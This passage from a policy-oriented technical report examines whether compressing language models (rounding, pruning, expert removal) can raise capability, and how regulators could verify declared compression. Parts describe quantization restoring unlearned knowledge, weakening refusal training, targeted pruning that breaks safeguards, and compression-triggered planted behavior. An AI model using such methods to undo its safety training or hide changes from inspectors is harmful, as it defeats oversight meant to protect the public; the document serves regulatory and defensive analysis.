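Chips round as they add, however, so the order can affect the last digits. A chip that rounded to BF16 after every addition would calculate (256 + 1) + 1 as 256, because BF16 has no 257, and 256 + (1 + 1) as 258. Keeping the running total in a more precise format shrinks such differences but doesn't always remove them. Sometimes rounding is the only reason to rearrange a calculation. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) rewrites the attention calculation, which lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones, in a mathematically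 equivalent form that avoids overflow. A rule that demanded bit-identical outputs would exclude such changes. For reordering, the rule need only require that reversing the operation restores the parent's weights exactly.

Removing parts of a network can be exact too, but only under conditions that someone has to prove. Many older networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the unit always outputs zero, and an engineer can delete it without changing the network's output for any permitted input. If the inputs can go up to 2, the sum can reach 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the unit sometimes activates and deleting it changes the function.

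The engineer can also remove some units that are always active. With inputs between 0 and 1, the sum inside ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is never negative, so the unit always outputs x₁ + x₂ + 1. A neighboring unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3) always outputs twice that plus one. The engineer can delete the neighbor and compensate by adjusting the next layer's weights and biases (the constants that a network adds to its sums).

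In both cases the claim of exactness depends on the permitted inputs, so the company must declare them. The narrower the declaration, the more of the network the company can remove while still claiming exactness. *gemma4-31b-qat-text-only*, from inflaton, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 without the parts that process images and audio. Removing them should make no difference to a text prompt, but the derivative cannot process images. For a safe harbor, the permitted inputs should be everything the parent accepts, unless the authorities agree to something narrower.

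### How much exact pruning can remove

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) turned this reasoning into an algorithm and proved that its output matches the original network on the chosen inputs. For each unit, optimization software finds the highest sum the unit can reach on any of those inputs. If that sum is below zero, the unit can be removed. The algorithm was tested on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. When training included a mild penalty on large weights, it removed an average of 18.6 units from the first layer and 11.1 from the second in networks with two layers of 100 units. It removed none when training did not include the penalty. The networks trained with the penalty were also slightly more accurate, at 98.14 percent against 98.00.

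A year later, in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) made the search a median of 183 times faster on networks that classify small photographs by examining all the units in a single optimization problem instead of one problem for each. They removed up to 56 percent of the connections in those networks without changing the networks' function. The largest networks they studied had two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100, and they say the approach does not extend to very large ones. It also still depended on the penalty during training, which a company can't add to a finished model without training it again.

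Two of their side experiments show why substitutes for the proof should not qualify an operation for the list. In one, they skipped the optimization and assumed that any unit whose state never changed on the training examples would never change. A few of those units did change on the test examples, so this shortcut would have removed 0.6 to 1.2 percent too many units. In the other, they compared their method with the common practice of pruning the smallest weights first and found that a weight's size does not reliably show whether it can be removed harmlessly. Some connections they could delete without any effect had weights so large that pruning by size would have reached them only at the 99th percentile.

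Current language models leave even less room. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models mostly use smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU instead of ReLU, and so never produce activations of exactly zero. If the unit in the worked example used SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a sum between −3 and −1 would give an output that varies with the input, between about −0.14 and −0.28. According to *Prox* (2026), Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use a design built on SiLU.

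For smooth functions, exact removal depends on coincidences. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies networks with one hidden layer and the smooth function tanh, where a unit is removable in only four cases:

- its outgoing weight is zero
- its incoming weight is zero, so it adds only a constant
- another unit has exactly the same incoming weight and bias
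- another unit has exactly the opposite incoming weight and bias

Randomly chosen weights would almost never satisfy any of these. Farrugia-Roberts cautions that training does not choose weights at random, so such cases may still matter. But nothing suggests that they are common enough to shrink a large language model.

An engineer could replace the smooth functions with ReLU and look for zeros. The swap alone damages the model, and *R-Sparse* (2025) says the usual remedy is extensive further training. New models could also use ReLU from the start. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that SiLU gave only slightly higher task accuracy than ReLU in a 1.5-billion-weight model. The optimization software would still have to handle billions of weights, so exact pruning belongs on the list mainly for small networks.

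### Rounding by a fixed rule

Round-to-nearest is the simplest of the approximate transformations, and its effect on the weights is the easiest to bound. In a 4-bit copy, each group of weights has a scale equal to one seventh of its largest absolute value, and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of that scale. If a group contains 0.70, 0.337, 0.244 and −0.12, the scale is 0.10, the file stores 7, 3, 2 and −1, and the chip recovers 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10. No weight can move by more than half the scale, which is 0.05 in this example.

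That guarantee weakens if the group contains an outlier. If 2.10 replaces 0.70, the scale rises to 0.30 and the file stores 7, 1, 1 and 0. Two different weights have become equal and the smallest has become zero, so coarse quantization also does some pruning. The bound also applies only to the weights, not to the model's behavior. Small errors in thousands of weights can cancel or add up, so a derivative made this way still needs a capability test.

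Because the rule uses no data, only one result is possible once the company has declared the parent and the settings, which is a great advantage for a regulator. The company still has a little freedom to choose the number of bits, the size of the groups, how to compute the scale, and which layers to leave at 16 bits. If it made hundreds of copies with different settings and kept the one with the best exam score, it would be running a crude search, so the authorities should fix most of the settings in advance. A fixed rule is also predictable, so whoever trained the parent could have worked out what the rounded copy would be and planned for it.

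Public model pages already include parts of the necessary declaration. The page for Red Hat AI's *gemma-4-31B-it-FP8-dynamic* (2026) lists the parent model, the 8-bit format (FP8) used for both weights and activations, and the scaling method. The software matters as well. inflaton warns that the text-only Gemma 4 file is not bit-identical to Google's own quantized version, because the conversion process was different, and does not claim that the two are equivalent.

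### Letting sample data guide the compression

Calibration-guided methods such as GPTQ and SignRound keep a layer's outputs close to the parent model's on a set of sample inputs, even if some weights end up further from their original values. The choice of samples matters because an error in a weight changes the outputs more when that weight multiplies large or frequent inputs.

Pruning can use calibration data too. Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to run calibration data through the model, score the experts in each layer, and delete the lowest-ranked ones without retraining.

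*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each expert by multiplying the weight the router gave it by the size of its output, then averaging over the tokens for which the router picked it. Suppose the router picks expert A for 100 tokens, with a weight of 0.1 and an output of size 2, and expert B for five tokens, with a weight of 0.6 and an output of size 3. A scores 0.2 and B scores 1.8. Pruning the experts the router used least often would remove B, but REAP keeps it as a specialist that is rarely needed.

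Lasby and colleagues call the results "near-lossless" for writing code, meaning a loss of at most 2 percent on coding tests, even after they removed half the experts from Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Kimi-K2's average on those tests fell from 0.631 to 0.624, while its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.780 to 0.643. Serra and colleagues make a different kind of claim, and they prefer the word "exact" because others use "lossless" for any network whose overall accuracy holds up. Deleting an expert that the router could never pick would be exact, like deleting the unit that never activates, but REAP deletes experts that the router does pick. The same caution applies to deleting whole layers from a language model because test scores barely moved.

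The choice of calibration data strongly affects which skills survive pruning. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed, and several compressed models scored zero. A company could therefore use calibration data to steer a derivative toward particular skills. Deletion limits this steering, because every surviving weight is a copy of the parent's. Choosing 64 of 128 experts in each layer takes about 124 bits, so in a model with 50 such layers the data can determine at most 6,200 bits, less than a kilobyte. Choosing whether to round each of 70 billion weights up or down takes 70 billion bits, or nearly nine gigabytes. Both figures are upper limits, and most of these choices would teach a model nothing, but the difference suggests that calibrated rounding deserves closer scrutiny than expert pruning.

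As a safeguard, the authorities could publish the calibration data and require companies to use it. Calibrating on a single set of web text would ruin many coding models, so the authorities would need to publish several sets or a broad mixture. Lasby and colleagues found that a mixture gave lower accuracy than specialized data, though REAP performed better with it than the other methods they tested. Some loss of quality seems acceptable in exchange for an exemption, and a company that wants to use its own data can still apply for a permit.

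### Where compression becomes training

Retraining a pruned model to recover its lost accuracy is fine-tuning, which can add new skills in the same way that it restores lost ones, so the list should leave it out. Quantization-aware training and distillation have the same problem. Merging two separately trained models can bring in skills that the declared parent never had. Cesarano and Monperrus draw a similar line, grouping distillation and merging with training, and quantization and serialization with deployment.

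A few recent methods combine pruning with training. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses a light round of fine-tuning to decide which experts to delete. In its leanest form, this trains only 0.002 percent of the weights. If the company discarded the fine-tuned weights and kept only the ranking, the derivative would consist of copied weights, like REAP's, but the company would still have carried out a training run. *DPMA* (2026) uses gradient descent to learn how to blend the weights of deleted experts into the remaining ones, so the derivative contains weights that the parent did not have. Neither method should qualify automatically. The authorities could add the first to the list if they were willing to permit the small training run, while the second needs the kind of review they would give to fine-tuning.

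The table applies this reasoning to the main candidates. Every declaration would also identify the parent, the software and the precision of the arithmetic.

| Operation | Guarantee | Inputs to declare | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible compression and repackaging | Decoded weights and settings match the parent's bit for bit | File format and decoder, plus any second file needed for decoding | List, with no capability test |
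| BF16 to FP32 | Every weight keeps its value | Formats before and after | List, with a test only if the arithmetic changes |
| BF16 to FP16 | Weights are exact if all lie in the safe range, but activations may overflow | Result of the range check | List, with a capability test |
| FP32 to BF16 | A weight moves by at most about 0.4 percent, extremely small values aside | Rounding rule | List, with a capability test |
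| Reordering neurons | Reversing the order restores the parent, though outputs may differ by rounding | New order | List, with no capability test |
| Removing units that never activate | Same function on the permitted inputs, apart from rounding | Permitted inputs, deleted units and proof | List, with no capability test if the proof covers everything the parent accepts |
| Round-to-nearest quantization | No weight moves by more than half the scale | Bits, group size, scale rule and layers left alone | List with fixed settings and a capability test |
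| One-shot expert pruning, such as REAP | Surviving weights match the parent's | Calibration data, scoring rule and deleted experts | List with approved data and a capability test |
| Calibrated quantization, such as GPTQ and SignRound | Procedure aims only to match the parent's outputs | Calibration data, code, target and random seed | List with approved data and code, and a more thorough capability test |
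| Compression with retraining, quantization-aware training, distillation, or merging of separate models | None that limits new skills | Whatever the general rule requires | Leave off the list and treat as training |

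## What compression does to capability in practice

Most of the approximate operations on that list still need a capability test, and the test is easier to trust if compression rarely makes a model more capable. Studies of 4-bit copies support this for ordinary models. They mostly find small losses, along with a few gains that chance or scoring could explain. The exception is some models whose developers have suppressed something the model had learned, because rounding the weights can undo the suppression.

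### Reasoning, code and agents

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compares three reasoning models with 4-bit and 3-bit copies of them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so small errors can build up from step to step. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six tests of mathematics, science, logic and programming. The ranges cover copies made with different quantization methods.

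| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 38.1 | 33.5 to 38.7 | 28.1 to 36.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |

The choice of method mattered most for the smallest model. At 4 bits, GPTQ lowered Qwen3-4B's score by less than a point, while round-to-nearest lowered it by 11 points and cut its score on AIME problems from 76.7 to 50.0. If the exemption covered only plain rounding, small reasoning models could therefore lose substantial accuracy even at 4 bits.

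In all three rows, the best 4-bit copy scored higher than its parent. This is weak evidence of a gain, because the comparison uses only the best of four or five copies and the tests were short. AIME had 30 questions, so each answer was worth 3.3 points, and the other tests had 100 questions each.

Lian and colleagues found that a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B solved 34 of 100 problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while the original model solved only 15. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but they report about 200 comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap. Scoring may also explain the gap. Phi-4 got zero on the same test because its answers did not fit the format that the testing software expected, and a milder mismatch could have lowered the original Qwen model's score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh,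 2026) reports that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer moved one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

Compressed models also tend to reason for longer. Quantizing Qwen3-4B to 4 bits with round-to-nearest lengthened its reasoning by 42.5 percent on average. Quantizing it to 3 bits with AWQ, which uses calibration data to protect the most influential weights, nearly quadrupled the length. Part of the accuracy that survives compression therefore comes from extra computation at inference, and a tester who cut off long answers would underrate the compressed model.

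Results for code are similar. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization largely preserves the correctness of generated programs. One method, AQLM, significantly improved correctness in one comparison, while another, QuIP#, significantly reduced it for both models on complex Python tasks. A study that makes many comparisons will usually find an occasional statistically significant gain by chance, so the AQLM result needs replication before anyone bases a rule on it.

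*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which write a program, run it, read the result and revise. Four models each attempted 115 competition problems three times. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 13.9 percent at 16 bits and about 11 percent at 4 bits, a drop that fell just short of statistical significance. Devstral, a model built for agent work, rose from 4.6 to 6.1 percent with AWQ, but that is an increase from only 16 to 21 solved attempts out of 345. No model solved any of the benchmark's hard problems at any precision, so the test could not show whether compression affects performance on them.

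The agents' behavior changed more than their scores. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded 17 times without running its code and 10 times after running it. All 25 of the AWQ-quantized copy's successes came after running code. Total successes barely changed, from 27 to 25, but a tester who gave the models no way to run code would have seen a steep drop.

4-bit copies appear to lose more performance on long inputs than on short ones. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* that 8-bit copies lost about 0.8 percent of performance on average, while 4-bit copies lost up to 59 percent on some tasks with long inputs.

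Pruning can affect skills very unevenly. Lasby and colleagues found that pruned versions of Kimi-K2 kept their coding ability but did much worse on multiple-choice questions. This makes certification harder than a uniform loss would, because a model that is much weaker overall can keep nearly all of one dangerous skill.

### Steady averages and changing answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same after compression even when many of its individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting "flips", answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Singh counted flips in 1,707 published comparisons of models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. The share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, but in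 128 of those it got different questions right.

A model and its compressed copy can have the same average score and still differ widely in which questions they answer correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) works out the bounds. If each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, they must share at least 20 correct answers, because two groups of 60 cannot fit into 100 with less overlap, and they may share as many as 60. The scores alone don't show where in that range they fall.

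For a safe harbor, the important changes are answers that flip from wrong to right. These are probably accidents if they are scattered across subjects, but when they cluster in a subject such as virology, the average hides a gain in an area regulators care about.

There is some evidence that ordinary compression does not push a model's close choices in a consistent direction. A language model chooses its next token by comparing probabilities, so a small change can flip the choice when the top two candidates are close. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 802 copies of 19 open models, altered by methods that included quantization, several kinds of pruning, the removal of whole layers and random noise. Where the choice was close, the alterations narrowed the gap between the top candidates about as often as they widened it, with a median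 of 50.4 percent narrowed. The compression methods' effect on these gaps looked much like that of random noise of the same strength.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports the same balance in a model's judgments. When Qwen2.5-7B judged which of two answers was better, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37 percent of its decisions. Ninety-four went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points.

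Neither study tested for clusters by subject, and Felicio did not measure task scores. Still, changing the weights in no particular direction is very unlikely to build a skill that depends on many coordinated weights. It can much more easily destroy a delicate adjustment, and if that adjustment was hiding a skill, the skill comes back.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers use unlearning to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Since this can ruin the whole model, developers usually take small steps and add a constraint that preserves performance on other material.

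In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how compressing a model after unlearning affects what it retains. They used two models with 7 billion weights, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. They applied six unlearning methods meant to remove the novels and part of the news collection, then measured how closely each model could continue the original text and how well it answered questions about it. For the four methods with a constraint meant to preserve the model's other abilities, they report that the models retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at 16 bits and 83 percent after plain rounding to 4 bits.

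The 83 percent figure depends on which model is used as the baseline. For one method, the score for reproducing the novels fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning and rose to 75.6 after rounding. Zhang and colleagues call this 89 percent retention because they divide by 85.3, the score of a 4-bit copy of the original model. Divided by the original's score, it is 76 percent. When the 16-bit original is the baseline throughout, the text and question scores in their main results average about 23 percent before rounding and 62 percent after it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives 13 and 54 percent for the news articles, which matches the text-reproduction scores on that baseline. The recovery is large on any of these measures, but 83 percent is the wrong figure for a regulator who wants to know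 how much of the original capability has returned.

The result of a non-increase test also depends on which model counts as the parent. The 4-bit copy is much more capable on this material than the unlearned model but, like most compressed models, somewhat less capable than the original, which here is the model before unlearning. A company that declared the unlearned model as the parent would therefore fail an honest test on this material, even though plain rounding could not have taught the model any of the Harry Potter text.

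#### Why rounding erases the edit

Suppose a weight is 0.512 before unlearning and 0.520 after it. On a grid with steps of 0.1, both round to 0.5, so the edit disappears. The edit survives only if the two values lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 0.548 and 0.556 do. If weights are spread evenly, an edit of 0.008 has an 8 percent chance of crossing a boundary. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps about 16 times finer, or 0.00625. There the first two values round to 0.5125 and 0.51875, so the edit survives. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that 8-bit rounding changed their results very little.

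*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much a model's weights changed when it unlearned news articles. Unlearning left 83 percent of the weights unchanged, and the average change was about 0.00003. Quantizing to 4 bits rounded the weights to a grid with steps of 0.268. At least 99.9 percent of them rounded to the same value as in the original model, so the 4-bit versions of the original and unlearned models were almost identical.

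This explanation is probably incomplete. At 8 bits, more than 99 percent of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's test also matched the original model's, yet Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting mostly survived at 8 bits. Either the few weights that still differ account for much of the forgetting, or the two teams' quantization grids differ too much to compare. Wang and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, in which unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region where the forgetting works, and a small change to the weights in almost any direction moves it out. On that account, unlearning can fail even if rounding does not return the weights to their old values.

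In the tests on news articles, the more careful quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much of the forgotten material as plain rounding did. Zhang and colleagues point out that both methods calibrate on general text, which does not cover that material.

Quantization also restored some of the knowledge that developers had wanted to keep but unlearning had damaged. In one case, the score on news articles outside the unwanted set rose from 34.2 to 47.7. After unlearning with RMU, a method that works on a model's internal representations, another model scored zero on questions about the Harry Potter material it was meant to retain. After 4-bit quantization, it scored 41.8. A certifier therefore has to test subjects beyond the forbidden one.

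Rounding cannot restore material that the developer kept out of training. As a control in the same study, Zhang and colleagues also compressed models that had never seen the unwanted text. At 4 bits, the models' scores for reproducing it fell slightly, from 20.8 to 18.5 for the news and from 14.3 to 13.6 for the novels. (The scores are above zero because even guesses from a model that never saw the text share some words with it.) One question score rose by about three points and the other fell by about five.

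#### Whether better unlearning solves the problem

Mishra and Mehreen propose a remedy, also called QUAIL, which adds a penalty whenever the unlearned model's raw output scores are too close to the original's, in order to force edits large enough to survive rounding. Their results on the news articles do not support their conclusion that it makes forgetting much more robust. After 4-bit rounding, the score for reproducing the text was 24.4 with ordinary unlearning and between 24.2 and 37.0 with QUAIL, depending on the settings. A 4-bit copy of the original model scored 36.2.

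Larger edits to selected parts of the network have worked better. With one unlearning method, Zhang and colleagues' remedy held text reproduction on the novels to 16.4 after rounding, compared with 75.6 without it. But with a different method, it reduced the model's score on a general factual test to zero. Wang and colleagues also reduced recovery but did not eliminate it. In one of their tests, the 4-bit model's score on questions about the unwanted news fell from 50.9 to 33.0, and its score on the news it should have kept fell from 45.8 to 38.9.

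In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found a harsher version of this trade-off. They unlearned facts about fictitious authors by training adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and then simulated rounding the adapters to 4 bits. When they unlearned with gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the unwanted facts from 2.8 to 26.2 percent. Their remedy held that accuracy to about 4 percent, but accuracy on the facts the model should have kept fell from 52 to under 5 percent.

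Two details limit what a regulator can conclude from the experiment. The recovery did not appear when Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the model and used a real 4-bit format. They also call 8-bit rounding harmless, but in their simulation it reduced accuracy to zero even for models that had failed to unlearn anything, which suggests that the rounding broke the models.

The effects of some newer unlearning methods seem to survive compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of the removed knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, including on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a WMDP score of 24.4 percent at 16 bits and 26.3 percent when the developer unlearns a model that is already in 4-bit form, where guessing would score 25 percent. Quantizing after unlearning worked slightly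 less well but kept most of the effect. With the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), 4-bit quantization restored a little of the removed knowledge in Llama 2, changed nothing in Gemma and deepened the forgetting in Qwen2.

The large recoveries reported by Zhang and colleagues involve news, novels and facts about famous people. The WMDP results come from studies meant to present an unlearning method that resists such recovery. A certifier therefore should not assume that compression always restores dangerous knowledge, or accept a developer's word that the knowledge is gone. The certifier has to test each combination of parent model, unlearning method and number format.

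### Gains from removing components

Removing information from a network can also raise its score directly. In *The Truth Is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced selected weight matrices in language models with low-rank approximations, which keep a matrix's main patterns and discard the finer ones. Accuracy rose on several tasks, sometimes by a lot, with no further training. They suggest that the discarded patterns had been interfering with answers the model already stored.

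Their gains depended on the model, the task and the choice of matrix. They found good choices by trying many and scoring each on labeled examples. *Compress to Impress* (2025), by Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues including Sharma, also reports gains, with a much faster search. This supports the original finding, although a replication by a team with no shared members would be stronger evidence.

The search matters more for the safe harbor than the low-rank step does, because choosing a reduction by its exam score is the same crude search that fixed settings are meant to prevent in rounding. A low-rank reduction with fixed settings might be eligible, but there is less reason than with rounding to presume that it leaves capability unchanged.

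### Lost refusals and gained capability

If compression weakens a model's training to refuse some requests, users get answers that the parent would have withheld, even if the compressed copy contains no more knowledge. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates weakened refusal from added knowledge. They trained a model to respond "I do not know the answer" to questions about certain famous people, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. Higher scores in the table mean that the model revealed more.

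| Test | Before refusal training | After refusal training | Same model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | 85.9 | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| Direct questions | 76.4 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| Questions designed to get around refusals | 77.7 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

Refusal training greatly reduced what the model told people who asked questions but hardly affected its ability to fill in blanks, so the knowledge was still there. Compression then weakened the refusals, which made the model less safe by the question-answering measure, but its fill-in-the-blank score fell slightly. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent on the same material, rounding raised all three scores, as expected if it restored access to the knowledge itself.

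Refusing to discuss a celebrity is different from refusing to help with a weapon, so this experiment shows only that rounding can weaken refusal training. A developer can also weaken it deliberately by pruning. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that removing about 3 percent of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safe behavior, compromised its safeguards with little effect on its usefulness. Pruning that does not target those weights need not have the same result, but the finding is a good reason for an exemption to forbid companies from choosing their own pruning criteria.

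A cap on training is meant to limit what a model can do, and refusals mostly affect which requests it will answer. Testers who work around the refusals in both the original and the derivative should find the same capability in each, so the derivative would pass. It might still be more dangerous to release if its refusals are weaker. A stricter capability test would not detect this, so the authorities would need a separate check on safeguards.

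Unlearning makes the distinction less clear, because the restored knowledge must in some sense have survived in the weights. In principle, a skilled tester may have been able to find it in the parent, in which case compression raised nothing. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a range of attacks, including adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, recovered less than 20 percent of the knowledge from an unlearned model. If rounding the weights restores knowledge that a determined tester could not recover, a rule based on what testers can measure should count the result as a rise in capability.

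### Which parents deserve the presumption

The case for presuming no increase in capability is strongest for plain rounding of an ordinary parent model to 8 or 4 bits. Measured gains are small or doubtful, losses are common, and where the model was close to choosing a different answer, the changes seem to favor no particular direction. Calibrated methods such as GPTQ and AWQ have a similar record when they use general calibration data, and the presumption should cover them only in that case. At 3 bits and below, a general rise is even less likely. For expert pruning, the authorities can presume that overall ability will not rise, but they should not expect every skill to fall.

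The presumption should not apply to a parent model that has undergone unlearning, or any other light edit meant to suppress a capability, until someone has tested the compressed copy for the suppressed material. It is also unsafe for a parent of unknown origin, because a developer can plant behavior that appears only after compression. The declaration should therefore include the parent's training history as well as its checksum.

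The authorities could avoid much of the difficulty over unlearning by assigning an unlearned model the capabilities of its predecessor until the developer shows that the removal survives compression at every precision the safe harbor allows. A company would then gain nothing by unlearning a capability to get a model approved and then quantizing it to bring the capability back.

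## Checking that the declared operation was the one performed

The presumption that compression adds no capability covers only the operation the company declares. A company could fine-tune a model, round it to 4 bits and declare only the rounding, and the file would look like any other 4-bit copy. The most direct check is re-execution, in which inspectors repeat the declared operation on the parent model and compare the result with the declared derivative. If the two match bit for bit, the derivative contains no changes beyond those the declared operation makes.

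### Commit, declare, repeat, compare

Programmers already check ordinary software this way. In a reproducible build, an outsider compiles the published source code again and confirms that the result is identical to the released program. More than 96 percent of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, pass such a test. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, apply the idea to quantized models. Adapted to a safe harbor, their protocol has four steps:

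1. The company commits to the parent model by filing a cryptographic hash of its weights. This is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value, which stops the company from swapping in another parent later.
2. The company declares the operation and signs a list of everything else that affects the output. The list covers the settings, any calibration data, the software, the hardware, and parts of the model other than weights, such as its vocabulary.
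3. Inspectors confirm that the parent matches the filed hash, then run the declared operation on it.
4. They hash their own output and compare it with a hash of the declared derivative.

The company should file the parent's hash when the parent's approved training run ends, well before any compression. If it could file later, it could fine-tune the model in secret, register the fine-tuned version as the parent, and pass the check by rounding that version's weights as declared. For models older than the rule, the authorities would need to set a registration deadline.

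Inspectors should repeat the whole operation, because a sample can miss small edits. Liu and Tsai calculate that a quantized model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of weights. An inspector who picked blocks at random would have to check roughly 810,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks. If the company had altered only one block, the inspector would have to check 95 percent of the file for the same chance.

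### Matching a rounded file exactly

With round-to-nearest, anyone who quantizes the parent with the same settings gets the same stored numbers. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.337 and a scale of 0.10 always give 3. If secret fine-tuning had moved the weight to 0.36, the company's file would contain a 4 and the comparison would fail. If it had moved the weight only to 0.34, the file would still contain a 3, so that change would not affect the derivative.

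Many popular formats use a slightly more complicated rule. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, often tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model, with 1.5 billion weights, on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor. Each machine produced the same file every time it repeated a quantization. Across the two machines, the 8-bit files matched because that format does not search for a scale, but the files in the other three formats they tried differed.

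The cause was a small difference in how the two machines did arithmetic. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 0.01 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, but 0.0088 if it does both operations in one step and rounds once at the end. A difference like that can lead the search to a different scale, which changes the stored numbers throughout the block. When Liu and Tsai switched off the one-step operation with a compiler setting, all four formats matched across the machines, with no measurable loss of quality.

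Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight quantized files that a well-known publisher had made from four models. The publisher named the software release and shared the 16-bit weights and calibration statistics, but with these they could reproduce only one file. They also needed the compiler setting and a list of which parts of the model used which format, since a file labeled as 4-bit may store some parts at 5, 6 or 8 bits and others at full precision. With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files on the Linux machine. The eighth came from an older release whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

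A mismatch is therefore strong evidence of tampering only if the company kept complete records, which almost nobody does now. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files and found that none recorded the compiler settings and processor type, and only 19 named the software release. The missing records are small, so a safe harbor could reasonably require them and deny the exemption to companies that cannot supply them.

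### Repeating a calibrated method

To repeat GPTQ, SignRound or expert pruning, inspectors need the same calibration samples in the same order. When comparing GPTQ with AWQ, Singh kept the kind of record inspectors would want. For each run, a random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices) determined 128 samples of exactly 2,048 tokens, and Singh saved the document numbers and a hash of the tokens.

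Changing the seed changes the quantized file but has little effect on its quality. *REAL-Q* (2026) reports that its gradient-descent quantization method gives the same result every time once the calibration set is fixed. Five seeds produced five slightly different 4-bit copies of a small model, with perplexities between 21.57 and 21.68. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) An inspector who used the wrong seed would get an equally good copy that did not match the company's file. The authorities should issue the seed after the company has filed the parent model's hash, so that the company cannot search for a favorable seed.

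Even with the right seed, a rerun may not reproduce the original result on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. In the fine-tuning experiments of *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds. The experimenters had not switched on the software options that force a GPU to repeat its calculations exactly. Without those options, parts of the chip may add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can also change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together).

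Inspectors can repeat inference exactly if they know the conditions under which it ran. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several families of language models on Nvidia GPUs with ordinary software. The outputs were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software versions, the weights, the division of work among chips and the batch size all stayed the same. Separate cards of the same type, rented from different cloud providers, also produced identical outputs. The only true randomness came from certain routines for unpacking integer-quantized weights, because these routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. One GPTQ model's outputs varied between runs with such a routine but not with a different one.

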